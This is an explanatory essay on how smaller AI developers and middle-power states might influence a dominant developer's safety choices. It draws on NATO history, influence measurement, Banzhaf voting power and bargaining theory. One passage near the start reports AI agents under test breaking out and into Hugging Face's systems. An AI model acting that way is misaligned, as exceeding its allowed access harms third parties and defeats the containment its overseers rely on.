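# How smaller developers and states can influence a dominant party's AI safety choices

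## The dominant and the smaller parties in AI, and what binds them

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, answer questions in most fields and carry out long tasks on a computer. A handful of companies build them, almost all based in the United States or China. Other developers and states buy access to these models, build products on them, or live with their effects. A leading company's decision about how long to test a new model, or whether to hold it back, therefore affects many people who had no part in it.

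Alliances between states have long had the same difficulty. NATO's European members have relied on American forces since 1949, and therefore on American decisions about how to use them. They have spent much of that time trying to influence those decisions. Their experience is one of the few guides to what the smaller parties in AI might achieve, although the comparison is limited because a company is not a state.

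### The basic terms

A *safety choice* is a decision on how much to test, secure, delay or limit an AI system before training, internal use or release. One example is how tightly to seal off a system during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves) when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face was thus affected by a safety choice that OpenAI had made. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) cites the breach as one reason other governments want a say.

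A *coalition* is a group of parties that cooperate under a shared arrangement while keeping separate interests and the ability to leave. One example is Pax Silica, an initiative the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of semiconductors, minerals and other things AI depends on. Its declaration is nonbinding and had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

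The *dominant party* in a coalition is the member that could carry out the main activity without the others, when the others could not do so without it. In Pax Silica, the United States is the dominant party in training frontier models. A *smaller party* is a member state or developer that cannot carry out the activity at the same level alone. Japan is a smaller party despite its wealth. Its industrial consortium Noetra is developing models for robots and factories, but Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the computing cluster it plans will need about 27,500 Nvidia processors and so will remain exposed to American jurisdiction.

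Japan is also a *middle power*, meaning a state other than the United States and China with enough market, industry or diplomatic weight to affect AI rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a middle power hosts no *frontier developer* (a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached). Such a state has to govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". It can still regulate how people use a model inside its borders, but by then the developer has settled much of what the model can do.

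The last term, *multi-lab regime*, means the set of agreements, laws and habits under which several frontier developers work at the same time. The American regime is a patchwork. California's Senate Bill 53 regulates frontier developers. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, adds a voluntary framework in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. Companies also make their own promises, some of them jointly.

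### Who leads and who follows

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the leading AI developers at the end of 2026, followed by Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish models not far from the frontier, often as open weights, which anyone can download and run. The United States is ahead of China, and both are well ahead of all other states.

How far ahead depends a good deal on the measure. The Stanford AI Index, which Brookings cites, puts American private investment in AI at nearly $286 billion in 2025 and China's at $12.4 billion, a ratio of 23 to 1. That overstates the gap, because the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money. In computing power the ratio is about 5 to 1: Tanner and colleagues report from a United Nations scientific panel that the United States holds roughly 75% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers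 and China 15%. And if one simply counts notable models, South Korea's science ministry credits the United States with 59 in 2025 and China with 35, which is less than 2 to 1. (A count of models takes no account of how good each one is.)

The middle powers are in a weaker position on all of these measures. Together they have about 10% of that supercomputing capacity. South Korea, one of the stronger among them, produced eight notable models in 2025. The European Union's programme for large AI computing centres has a headline value of €30 billion, including hoped-for private money, while five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026. Not all of the American money goes to AI, but most of the difference would remain after adjusting for that.

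The best-known smaller developers are Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. Schwab and colleagues treat both as boundary cases. Each trains and releases its own general-purpose models, but outside estimates suggest that by July 2026 neither had trained one with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold for a frontier model under California's law. Training compute is only a proxy for capability, since a skilled team can do more with less, but skill can't easily make up for a large gap in compute. Mistral also relies increasingly on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers. The Institute of Foundation Models, a laboratory of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, differs somewhat in having the backing of the United Arab Emirates. State money can buy many chips, but they still have to come from abroad.

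### Why dominance depends on the matter in hand

A party can dominate one activity and depend on other parties for the next, so those figures are not a single ranking of which parties can direct the others.

Chips are the clearest case. American companies design the leading AI processors, but ASML of the Netherlands is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Brookings lists lithography, optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory among the things the American industry gets from Europe, Japan and South Korea. If the activity is making chips rather than training models, no member of Pax Silica meets the definition of a dominant party, because none could make chips without the others.

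China's position is mixed in another way. Its developers lead those of every middle power, but they want foreign processors that the American government rations. In November 2026 the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence was the H200. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the chip as second-tier. Bessent also said that Chinese orders were few because China was building its own chips, and that it was "probably many years behind", though he is not a neutral judge of China's progress.

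Developers answer to a *host state*, the state whose law they are chiefly subject to. Even a leading developer can temporarily lose control of its product to that state. In June 2026, an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, including customers in allied countries, until the government lifted the controls.

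But a host state does not always use the power it has. In the same month, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. American developers therefore keep most safety choices in their own hands, under a government that has shown it can intervene abruptly. Outsiders who hope to change such a choice can appeal to at least two parties, the developer and its host state, which may want different things.

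### The arrangements in force

The newest agreement among the leading American companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

The companies agreed to four layers of control, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes the text at length. First, each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. This monitoring will cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. Second, an internal team will check that these controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator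 will make its own assessment. Fourth, the internal team and the external evaluator will report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must ensure that the company fixes any problems.

All of this is voluntary. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, which also noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to. That makes it difficult to say how much the Accord changed. It did gain some dates on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies, with SpaceX attending for xAI. CNA (2026) reported the results from a White House statement:

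| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for implementing the internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The last item is the least binding, since a company that aims for a date and misses it has broken no promise. It would also be the first time anyone other than management checked whether the company had kept its other commitments.

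It is not entirely clear who may join the Accord. The signatories addressed their principles to every company that trains and deploys frontier models, but all six are American, and neither Mistral nor Cohere is among them. Each company makes its own decisions and hires its own auditor, who reports to that company's board. An embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with lasting, employee-like access inside a developer, would probably see more than the Accord requires. The companies also agreed to meet to establish common standards and best practices, and customers or regulators may one day hold smaller developers to standards those developers did not help write.

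The Frontier Model Forum is an older and more private body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 as an industry organisation for research and shared practice on frontier safety, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 its members agreed to share information with one another about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities in their models. The founders opened membership to companies that develop and deploy frontier models and show a commitment to safety. A company behind the frontier will struggle to meet the first condition, however careful it is. The member companies fund and govern the Forum, so a smaller developer gets little from it beyond published research unless the members choose to share more. Governments have no vote in it. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum but did not sign the Accord.

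The two leading states now have a dialogue on AI, which Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the two governments' statements side by side. The statements match closely, except that Washington calls it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing an "AI Dialogue". Both say its purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, and both promise a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither statement limits what either country's developers may build.

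The part closest to a safety choice came later. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By the time Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their governments had agreed in principle to explore a mechanism for notifying each other of serious incidents, but its scope and operation remained unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent also announced an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks.

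The dialogue's November session was a separate event. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave its date as 27 November and said that preparations were under way within the two countries' trade consultations. It is unclear whether the delegations met that day. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the first round in September, and the two governments are the only parties. The Tribune calls the arrangement a private room and contrasts it with a declaration on frontier AI by 20 states and the European Union, which neither the US nor China signed.

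Middle powers belong to coalitions convened by the United States or China. In addition to Pax Silica, the United States has a November 2026 declaration with nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom, on protecting sensitive AI technology. The signatories plan joint working groups, including one on AI security and resilience, as etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026) reported. China has its own World AI Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members. Joining these coalitions is easier than influencing what they decide. A draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August and which may never have been sent, would have told partners that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Brookings observes that the phrase is broad enough to cover efforts unrelated to China, including one that the middle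 powers might set up for themselves.

These states also cannot simply legislate to gain a say in safety choices. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty middle-power jurisdictions and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions are in binding law. Outside the European Union, none of the twenty legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Smaller developers cannot pass laws. Both groups can join some arrangements and could in principle leave them, but a few companies and the two governments with authority over them still make the safety choices.

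## What influence means and how it can be measured

Suppose a small state asks an AI developer to test its models for longer, and six months later the developer does so. The state's ministers will probably take the credit, and they may deserve it. But the developer's managers may have planned longer tests all along, or an accident at a rival company may have frightened them into it. Outsiders would struggle to tell which explanation is right.

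*Influence* is a change in the dominant party's decision that would not have occurred without the smaller party's action. The counterfactual test for influence compares the decision the dominant party made with the one it would have made if the smaller party had done nothing. Nobody can observe the second decision, so every claim of influence rests partly on an estimate.

The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B "would not otherwise do". He used "power" and "influence" interchangeably, and expressed them in probabilities. In one of his examples, the US Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes if the president appeals for a tax increase on national television and a 0.1 chance if he doesn't. The president's power over that decision is the difference, 0.3. If the two chances were equal,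 he would have no power over it.

Influence can also be negative. Dahl imagines a father whose son goes swimming whenever he is asked to mow the lawn, but would otherwise have stayed at home. A foreign government's public demand could conceivably also make a developer less likely to do what the government wants.

Betsill and Corell (2001) define influence more narrowly in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*. They count it only when a non-governmental organisation (NGO) intentionally passes on information that alters what negotiators do. That suits campaigners, who have mostly information to offer. But a state can also change a decision by withholding chips or access to its large market, so the broader definition works better for AI.

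### Four things that are easy to mistake for influence

The simplest mistake is to count agreement that already existed. Dahl imagines a man on a street corner who commands every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them because they would have done so anyway. A smaller party that asks a leader to do what it is already doing is in much the same position. In *A Small State's Guide to Influence in World Politics*, Long (2022) therefore advises small states to ask first how much their preferences differ from the great power's existing policy. If they differ little, getting the outcome they wanted is weak evidence of influence. The White House Accord raises this problem too, because some of its commitments were not new.

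Access to policy-makers is often hard to win, but it does not guarantee influence. In *Inclusion without Influence?*, Dür and de Bièvre (2007) asked whether NGOs concerned with development, human rights and the environment had changed European trade policy. They surveyed NGOs and business groups and studied two sets of negotiations closely. The NGOs had gained access to policy-makers but had largely failed to shift outcomes in their favour, according to the project's summary, MZES's *State-Society Relations in European Trade Policy*. Dür and de Bièvre's explanation is that such groups can do little to help or threaten a politician who wants to stay in office. A middle power invited to comment on a developer's safety plans should similarly ask what the developer would lose by ignoring its comments.

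A dominant party can also change its words without changing its conduct. When NATO adopted the Harmel Report in 1967, its members gained a new common text on dealing with the Soviet Union, but whether the United States then acted differently is a separate question. Likewise, a developer that adds a smaller party's paragraph to its safety policy but tests its next model for exactly as long as before has not made a new safety choice. It would be reasonable to speak of influence if the paragraph mattered later, for instance because employees used it to resist a rushed release.

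Finally, people claim credit for influence afterwards. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, cites the observation that lobby groups claim to have had an impact while officials claim to be free of outside influence. Both have obvious reasons to say so. Groups can also understate their influence for strategic reasons. In European trade policy, for example, NGOs complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain about the NGOs.

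Checking dates helps test a claim of influence, because the attempt has to come before the response. Dahl describes a company president whose officials comply at once with every policy he announces. He seems to be the one with influence until an investigator discovers that the head of sales had proposed each policy to him first. There also has to be some connection between the two parties. Neither condition proves influence, but a claim that fails either one can be dismissed early.

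### A safeguard the developer had already planned

In a harder, hypothetical case, a small state asks a developer to let outside specialists spend 30 days testing its next model for dangerous hacking abilities before release. The developer agrees, and the state announces a success. A year later, a leaked document shows that the developer's managers had approved the same 30-day test two months before the state's request.

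By the counterfactual test, the state had no influence on the decision to adopt the safeguard. If the managers had planned to allow only 14 days and the state's request persuaded them to allow 30, the state's influence would be the extra 16 days.

It may still have influenced whether the developer kept the safeguard, since companies often drop plans. Suppose the plan to run the test had a 70% chance of surviving until release, and the promise to the state raised that to 95%. Dahl's measure then gives the state an influence of 0.25 over keeping the test, and none over adopting it. That influence could matter a good deal if a rival released a model early and the managers looked for ways to save time.

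The managers may also have approved the test because they expected the state to ask for it. Dür gives a similar example from farming. The European Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react to any reform, so the lobbies can have influence with very little visible lobbying. An investigator would then have to look for the earlier events that created the expectation, such as the state passing a law or complaining about an earlier model.

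The test gives an odd result when two states make the same request and either request would have been enough alone. Removing one request changes nothing, so the definition, read literally, gives neither state any influence. It is more sensible to consider what would have happened without either request and credit the two states jointly.

### Tracing a decision through the records

Nobody outside the company could have settled the case above without the leaked document. Researchers look for such documents when they use process-tracing, which Dür describes as the most frequently used way to study interest groups' influence in the European Union. They follow a decision step by step, tracing what the smaller party wanted, what it did, whom it reached, how the decision-makers responded, and what they finally decided.

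Dür's main example is a study in which Maria Green Cowles argued that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of business leaders, helped to get the Single European Act passed in the 1980s. Her evidence was that the group's members had access to the key decision-makers, that their ideas reappeared in the decisions, and that the timing fitted. The great advantage of a thorough study of this kind is that it can also test rival explanations. Christensen's *Studying expert influence* recommends adding text-reuse analysis, which finds one document's wording in another. This can help establish where a clause came from, but not whether anyone acted on it.

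This method is weak where records have gaps. Dür warns that an investigator who applies it strictly will tend to underestimate influence, because a missing document can be mistaken for evidence that there was no influence. Official inquiries can open government papers, as Britain's Iraq Inquiry did for British dealings with Washington, but a developer's internal plans are usually private. Interviews fill some of the gaps, but they rely on people who have faulty memories and reputations to protect.

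Investigators can also disagree about how much influence the same records show. An oil companies' forum opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution, and the EU did not create one. The researcher who traced the case still judged the forum not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür replies that a group that gets what it wants in this way should count as highly influential. The same disagreement could arise over a smaller party that changes one technical detail of a safety test, since such details can determine whether the test finds anything.

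### Comparing outcomes with wishes

Another method avoids the records and looks at results. Researchers call it preference attainment. They establish what each party wanted and measure how close the outcome came. In one version, which Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz applied to 15 European legislative proposals, the calculation is:

influence = distance from wish to starting position − distance from wish to outcome

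If a state wants 90 days of testing and a developer first plans 30 but settles on 45, the gap between the developer's position and the state's shrinks from 60 days to 45, giving the state an influence score of 15. Researchers can repeat this calculation for many decisions, including ones the parties reached in secret, so they are not limited to a few well-documented cases.

But the score measures movement regardless of its cause, so an accident elsewhere could have produced all 15 days. The score can also miss real influence. If the developer was about to cut its tests from 30 days to 10 and the state's objections stopped it, the outcome stays at 30 and the state scores zero, although it prevented a 20-day cut. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that assessments of success differ depending on whether researchers account for the reversion point, meaning what would happen if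 the parties reached no decision.

Stated wishes are also unreliable. A government that hopes to extend a 30-day period to 45 days may ask for 90. If it gets 45, it has everything it wanted, but only a quarter of the change it asked for. A simple average across issues ignores how much each one matters. Dür points out that a group that wins on only 20% of issues may have won on every one it cared about.

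Researchers used a related technique to compare the parties to the 1992 climate convention in pairs, asking whose position was closer to the final text. By this measure, the United States had substantially less influence than the European Union and Japan, and only slightly more than the oil-exporting countries. This is a strange result for a dominant party. Dür suggests that the technique penalises parties with extreme positions, because it measures how close they were to the outcome rather than how far they moved it.

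He expects preference attainment to overestimate influence and process-tracing to underestimate it, and he recommends combining them. That seems right for AI too, although the methods may disagree and there is no formula for reconciling them.

### Calculating voting power

When a coalition votes, one can calculate in advance how often each member's vote could settle the result. Several international bodies have given their members unequal votes. Intelsat, the satellite organisation, weighted votes by members' stakes in the system. The European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, gave more votes to more populous states.

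In the EEC's Council of Ministers in 1958, Germany, France and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass, so Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other states in favour had exactly 11 votes between them. Because every other state had an even number of votes, their total could never be 11, and Luxembourg could never change the result under this rule.

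The same reasoning gives a figure for the other members. For any one state, the other five can vote yes or no in 32 different ways. The state is decisive when the proposal passes with its vote and fails without it. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) gives Belgium 6 decisive cases. In each, two large states and the Netherlands vote in favour, with or without Luxembourg. France has 10 decisive cases and Luxembourg has none.

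A member's *Banzhaf share* is its number of decisive cases divided by the total for all members. It is named after John Banzhaf, an American jurist who worked on the problem in the 1960s. The total for the 1958 Council is 42 (10 each for three members and 6 each for two), so France's share is about 0.24, Belgium's 0.14 and Luxembourg's zero.

These counts also show a flaw in judging influence by success. If all six states voted by tossing coins, Luxembourg would be on the winning side by luck in 32 of the 64 possible combinations of votes. Lionel Penrose, who had devised a similar measure in 1946, removed the luck by doubling a member's success rate and subtracting one. Luxembourg then scores zero. France, which is on the winning side in 42 of the 64 combinations, scores 0.31, equal to its share of decisive cases, 10 out of 32.

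Suppose an AI council decides by simple majority, and one dominant party has 55 votes while three smaller parties have 15 each. The dominant party can pass or defeat anything by itself. The other three hold 45% of the votes but have no voting power, even if they act together.

A different rule would change this considerably. Give the dominant party (A) 50 votes, B 20, and C and D 15 each, and require 66 votes to pass a motion. Five combinations now reach 66:

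| Members in favour | Votes | Members whose vote is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70 | A, B |
| A, B, C | 85 | A, B |
| A, B, D | 85 | A, B |
| A, C, D | 80 | A, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | A |

A is decisive five times, B three times, and C and D once each. Dividing by the total of ten gives Banzhaf shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. B has only five more votes than C but three times the share, because A and B together can reach the required 66 votes, while A and C have 65. If the requirement fell by one vote to 65, A could pass a motion with any one partner. The shares would then be 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so B would have no more influence than C or D despite its extra votes.

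Smaller parties can also gain by voting together. If B, C and D always cast their 50 votes as a bloc, neither they nor A can pass anything alone, and the bloc's share is 0.5. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) applies this idea to the 1958 Council. If Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg first took a majority vote among themselves and then cast all 5 of their votes the same way, Luxembourg's vote would decide the bloc's position half the time, and the bloc would decide the Council's outcome in three cases out of eight. Multiplying the two gives Luxembourg a 0.1875 chance of being decisive, up from zero and equal to Belgium's.

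All these shares compare members under one rule and should not be used to compare rules. In a council of three equal members, each has a Banzhaf share of one third whether decisions need a majority or unanimity. But Felsenthal and Machover calculate that a member is decisive half the time under majority voting and only a quarter of the time under unanimity.

### What voting figures leave out

These figures apply to only one voting rule, and the EEC had several. Luxembourg's vote was powerless when the Council voted on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive. In weighted votes on other matters, at least four of the six states also had to agree, so Luxembourg could supply the fourth vote. Many Council decisions required unanimity until the end of 1965 (CVCE, 2006), which gave Luxembourg the same veto as France.

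A more serious problem for AI is that a member may have the right to act alone. The dominant party in the second invented council needs at least one partner to pass a motion, and its Banzhaf share is 0.5. But if it is a developer that is free to release its model whatever the council decides, that share is a very poor measure of its control over the release. The White House Accord is close to this case, because each company makes its own decisions.

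Members can also gain influence by refusing to take part. France boycotted the Council from June 1965 to January 1966 because it feared that majority voting would endanger the common agricultural policy. Under the compromise that ended the crisis, talks affecting a state's vital interests would continue until every member could accept the result. France had no more votes than Italy, and counting the cases in which its vote was decisive would not have predicted this outcome.

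Such calculations also omit control of the agenda. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, argue that they handle members' preferences badly and cannot capture the power to decide what is put forward. Suppose that only D may draft safety standards in the invented council, and the others may only accept or reject them. D could then propose the standard it likes best among those A and B would accept, so a share of 0.1 would badly understate its influence.

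Felsenthal and Machover accept that the figures don't measure members' actual power on known issues. They defend the figures mainly as a tool for designing voting rules, where the designer should ignore what particular members want, and add that researchers can model procedures with several stages. This defence is fair, and the Banzhaf share would be useful to anyone drafting the rules of a future AI council, but it is much less useful for finding out who changed a particular safety choice.

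The figures also leave out informal persuasion. Thorhallsson and Steinsson (2017) argue in *Small State Foreign Policy* that small states can benefit in negotiations because their administrations are informal and give diplomats freedom. For example, Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, held the Council's presidency during the French boycott. He used his good personal relations to keep the governments talking, chaired the meetings of 1966 and proposed the compromise. Another chairman might have reached a similar deal, so how much influence he had is uncertain. But he was well placed to have some, even though Luxembourg was the one state whose vote could never change the result under the Council's best-known rule.

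## Why a stronger party sometimes gives way

A state or company sometimes changes course because a weaker partner wants it to, even when it could act alone. Most theories about why this happens come from the study of military alliances. In some, the weaker party's influence comes mainly from what it could do if it left, and in others it comes mainly from the people it knows inside the stronger party's government.

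### Bargaining with an alternative in hand

The simplest theory treats a coalition as a bargain. Suppose two parties can produce something together that is worth 100. The dominant party would get 60 if they made no deal, and the smaller party would get 10. These are their outside options, and neither will accept less. Cooperation therefore creates a surplus of 100 − 60 − 10 = 30. If they split the surplus equally, each gets its outside option plus 15:

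- dominant party: 60 + 15 = 75
- smaller party: 10 + 15 = 25

Now suppose the smaller party finds another possible partner, which raises its outside option to 30. The surplus falls to 10 and each side gets 5 of it, so the dominant party ends up with 65 and the smaller party with 35. The dominant party has given up 10 units although it is no weaker than before. It would also end up with 65 if the smaller party's option had stayed at 10 and the dominant party's had fallen from 60 to 40. If the smaller party's option rose above 40, the two would gain nothing by cooperating and the coalition would probably break up.

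The units can stand for benefits other than money. A group of middle powers that buys a developer's models could take its extra 10 units as lower prices or as longer testing before each release. The theory predicts how much a smaller party can get but not what it will ask for, and a government with new leverage over a developer may well use it to get cheap computing rather than longer testing.

The equal split follows from a solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It assumes that both sides know the outside options and will keep to the deal. In this example, it also assumes that each side uses its outside option for as long as they disagree. The prediction changes if a party can use its outside option only by leaving for good, because its threat to leave is then believable only if it would do better by leaving than by staying.

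This time the parties start from an even split of 50 each. The dominant party could get 60 elsewhere, so the smaller party has to concede 60 and keeps 40. Raising the smaller party's outside option from 10 to 30 now changes nothing, because both are worth less than 40. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared the two predictions in laboratory bargaining, and the results fitted this prediction better than the equal split of the surplus.

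A smaller party's threat to switch is stronger if it is already using its alternative. A ministry that runs some services on an open-weight model can keep running them while it argues with a leading developer. Its threat would be much weaker if it had to rebuild everything first, even if the rebuilt system would eventually be just as good.

### When small allies pay less than their share

In the 1960s, the United States spent a larger share of its income on defence than its NATO allies did, and many Americans thought their country was getting the worse of the bargain despite being the stronger party. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, explained the difference in spending without assuming that Americans were more generous or Europeans less responsible.

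In one economic model of alliances, defence is a public good, meaning that its benefits reach even members that have not paid, or that extending them to one more member costs little. Each member acts in its own interest and buys more defence only while the next unit is worth more to that member than it costs.

Their example has two nations with the same costs, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Say that Big Atlantis would buy 100 units of defence if it were alone, and Little Atlantis 20. If both kept this up as allies, each would enjoy 120 units, and the last few would be worth less to either than they cost. Big Atlantis cuts back until the total is 100. Little Atlantis never wanted more than 20, so it buys none at all. (The result is less extreme if one allows for income. Free defence leaves Little Atlantis richer, and it may spend some of the difference on extra defence.)

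In 1964, NATO members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their national product on defence. The United States spent 9.0%, Belgium 3.7%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. But Portugal, the second-smallest economy in the alliance, spent 7.7%. The rank correlation between the size of a member's economy and the share it spent is 0.49, where 1 would mean the two orders were identical. Without Portugal, which was fighting colonial wars in Africa, the correlation rises to 0.73.

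Olson and Zeckhauser also make an exception for all-out war, when countries may want all the defence they can get, so an ally's contribution does not tempt them to cut their own. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as American mobilisation gave it growing allied strength to rely on.

Under this theory, Big Atlantis buys its 100 units for its own benefit, so it cannot easily threaten to stop, and Little Atlantis is free to refuse its requests. But an ally that contributes nothing has no contribution to withhold and no say over the total. Big Atlantis buys only the amount that suits itself, although the two together would gain from more.

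Safety testing by a leading AI developer is partly a public good, like defense within NATO. If the developer finds a dangerous flaw before release, it protects many people who paid nothing for the test. But the developer will tend to test only as much as suits its own interests. Countries that want longer tests could offer to share the cost, which would also give them leverage, since they could withdraw the money. The comparison with NATO is limited because its members broadly agreed about whom they were defending against, while a developer and a foreign government may disagree about whether a risk is real.

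Allies that distrust each other may behave differently. Niou and Zeigler's *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* models two allies fighting an outsider. Each side divides its resources between fighting and its economy, and if the allies win, they share the loser's remaining resources in proportion to what each put into the fight. If the outsider has 40 units of resources, the larger ally 40 and the smaller ally 20, the formula for allies that do not fear each other has the larger ally put about 17 units (43% of its resources) into the fight and the smaller one about 5 (23%). The smaller ally therefore contributes less than its proportional share, as in NATO.

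If the model includes the risk that the allies will turn on each other, the pattern reverses and the weaker ally commits the higher proportion of its resources, because its spending now has to protect it from its partner as well. AI developers that cooperate on safety while competing for customers are arguably closer to this case than to NATO. A small developer might then put a lot of effort into a joint safety body because it is afraid of being left behind, but that effort would not in itself give it any more say. The model shows what follows from certain assumptions, which AI developers may or may not meet.

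### Leaving, complaining and the fear of being left

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people stay and complain for longer than they otherwise would. The possibility of exit usually makes complaints more effective, because managers know that the people complaining might leave.

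When exit is too easy, it can reduce the pressure on a stronger party to change. Hirschman's best-known example is the Nigerian railway, which stayed inefficient despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to the lorries, and those who remained were unlikely to complain. Some managers may even be glad to see their most demanding customers go. A small developer that leaves a safety agreement in protest could similarly relieve the remaining members of pressure.

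Hirschman's theory can explain too much. If a member's threat to leave works, exit has strengthened voice, and if the threat fails, exit was perhaps too easy or too hard. Loyalty is also difficult to measure except by seeing who stayed. His categories are more useful for working out what a smaller party could do than for predicting whether it will succeed.

The political scientist Glenn Snyder applied similar reasoning to states in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). An ally fears both that its partner will abandon it and that its partner will drag it into a war it doesn't want. Reducing one fear often increases the other. A state that backs its partner firmly is less likely to lose it, but the partner may then take more risks. Before the First World War, for example, the Russian foreign minister Sergei Sazonov warned against reassuring Serbia too strongly, in case it became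 more stubborn towards Austria-Hungary.

On Snyder's view, a stronger party gives way when it fears losing its partner more than the trouble the partner may cause. But Snyder developed the argument from alliances between European great powers, where losing a partner could decide a war. Kenneth Waltz held that weak allies matter far less to a superpower because their allegiance is unlikely to change the outcome. By this reasoning, almost all the fear of abandonment is on the smaller party's side.

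American governments have usually reassured their allies, even though nervous allies spend more on their own defence. If Waltz were entirely right, the United States would have little reason to do this. Eisenhower said that the whole NATO project would have failed if American troops in Europe had not come home within ten years, but they stayed for decades. Blankenship (2018) argues in *Promises under Pressure* that a stronger state reassures an ally when the ally could credibly leave and its departure would harm the stronger state.

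An ally usually leaves through smaller steps than ending a treaty, such as working towards its own nuclear weapons or improving relations with the other side. For example, according to the histories that Blankenship cites, East Germany pressed a reluctant Soviet Union to build the Berlin Wall by threatening to align itself more closely with China.

Blankenship tested the argument with statistics on American reassurance from 1950 to 2010, and with histories of American relations with West Germany, Japan, South Korea and Britain in the 1960s and 1970s. In these histories, the United States used reassurance to discourage allies from acquiring nuclear weapons or moving closer to Moscow. But it still obtained large contributions from West Germany and South Korea. Both were so exposed to attack that they needed American protection, which limited what they could gain by threatening to leave.

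An ally's wish to leave depends partly on how the stronger state has treated it, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Blankenship therefore looked at conditions that make leaving easier, such as military strength, the ability to build nuclear weapons, and the number of other possible partners. This is a sensible workaround, but it measures an ally's ability to leave rather than its threats to do so. Reassurance is also a fairly easy concession to make, because a government can send ministers and troops to an ally without changing the policy the ally objects to.

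The argument suggests that a country that could switch to Chinese open-weight models should have more leverage over an American developer than one that could not, provided the developer or its government would mind losing that country. A large market gives them a reason to mind, but a small country with an equally good alternative might leave without either of them caring very much.

### Friends inside the stronger government

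The discussion so far has treated the stronger party as a single actor with one set of interests. Robert Keohane's article *The Big Influence of Small Allies* (1971) drops this assumption. He described how small American allies, besides bargaining formally with Washington, built working relationships with particular parts of the American government and appealed to interest groups and the public. An ally that failed to persuade the State Department might do better with the armed services, which wanted to keep their bases on its territory.

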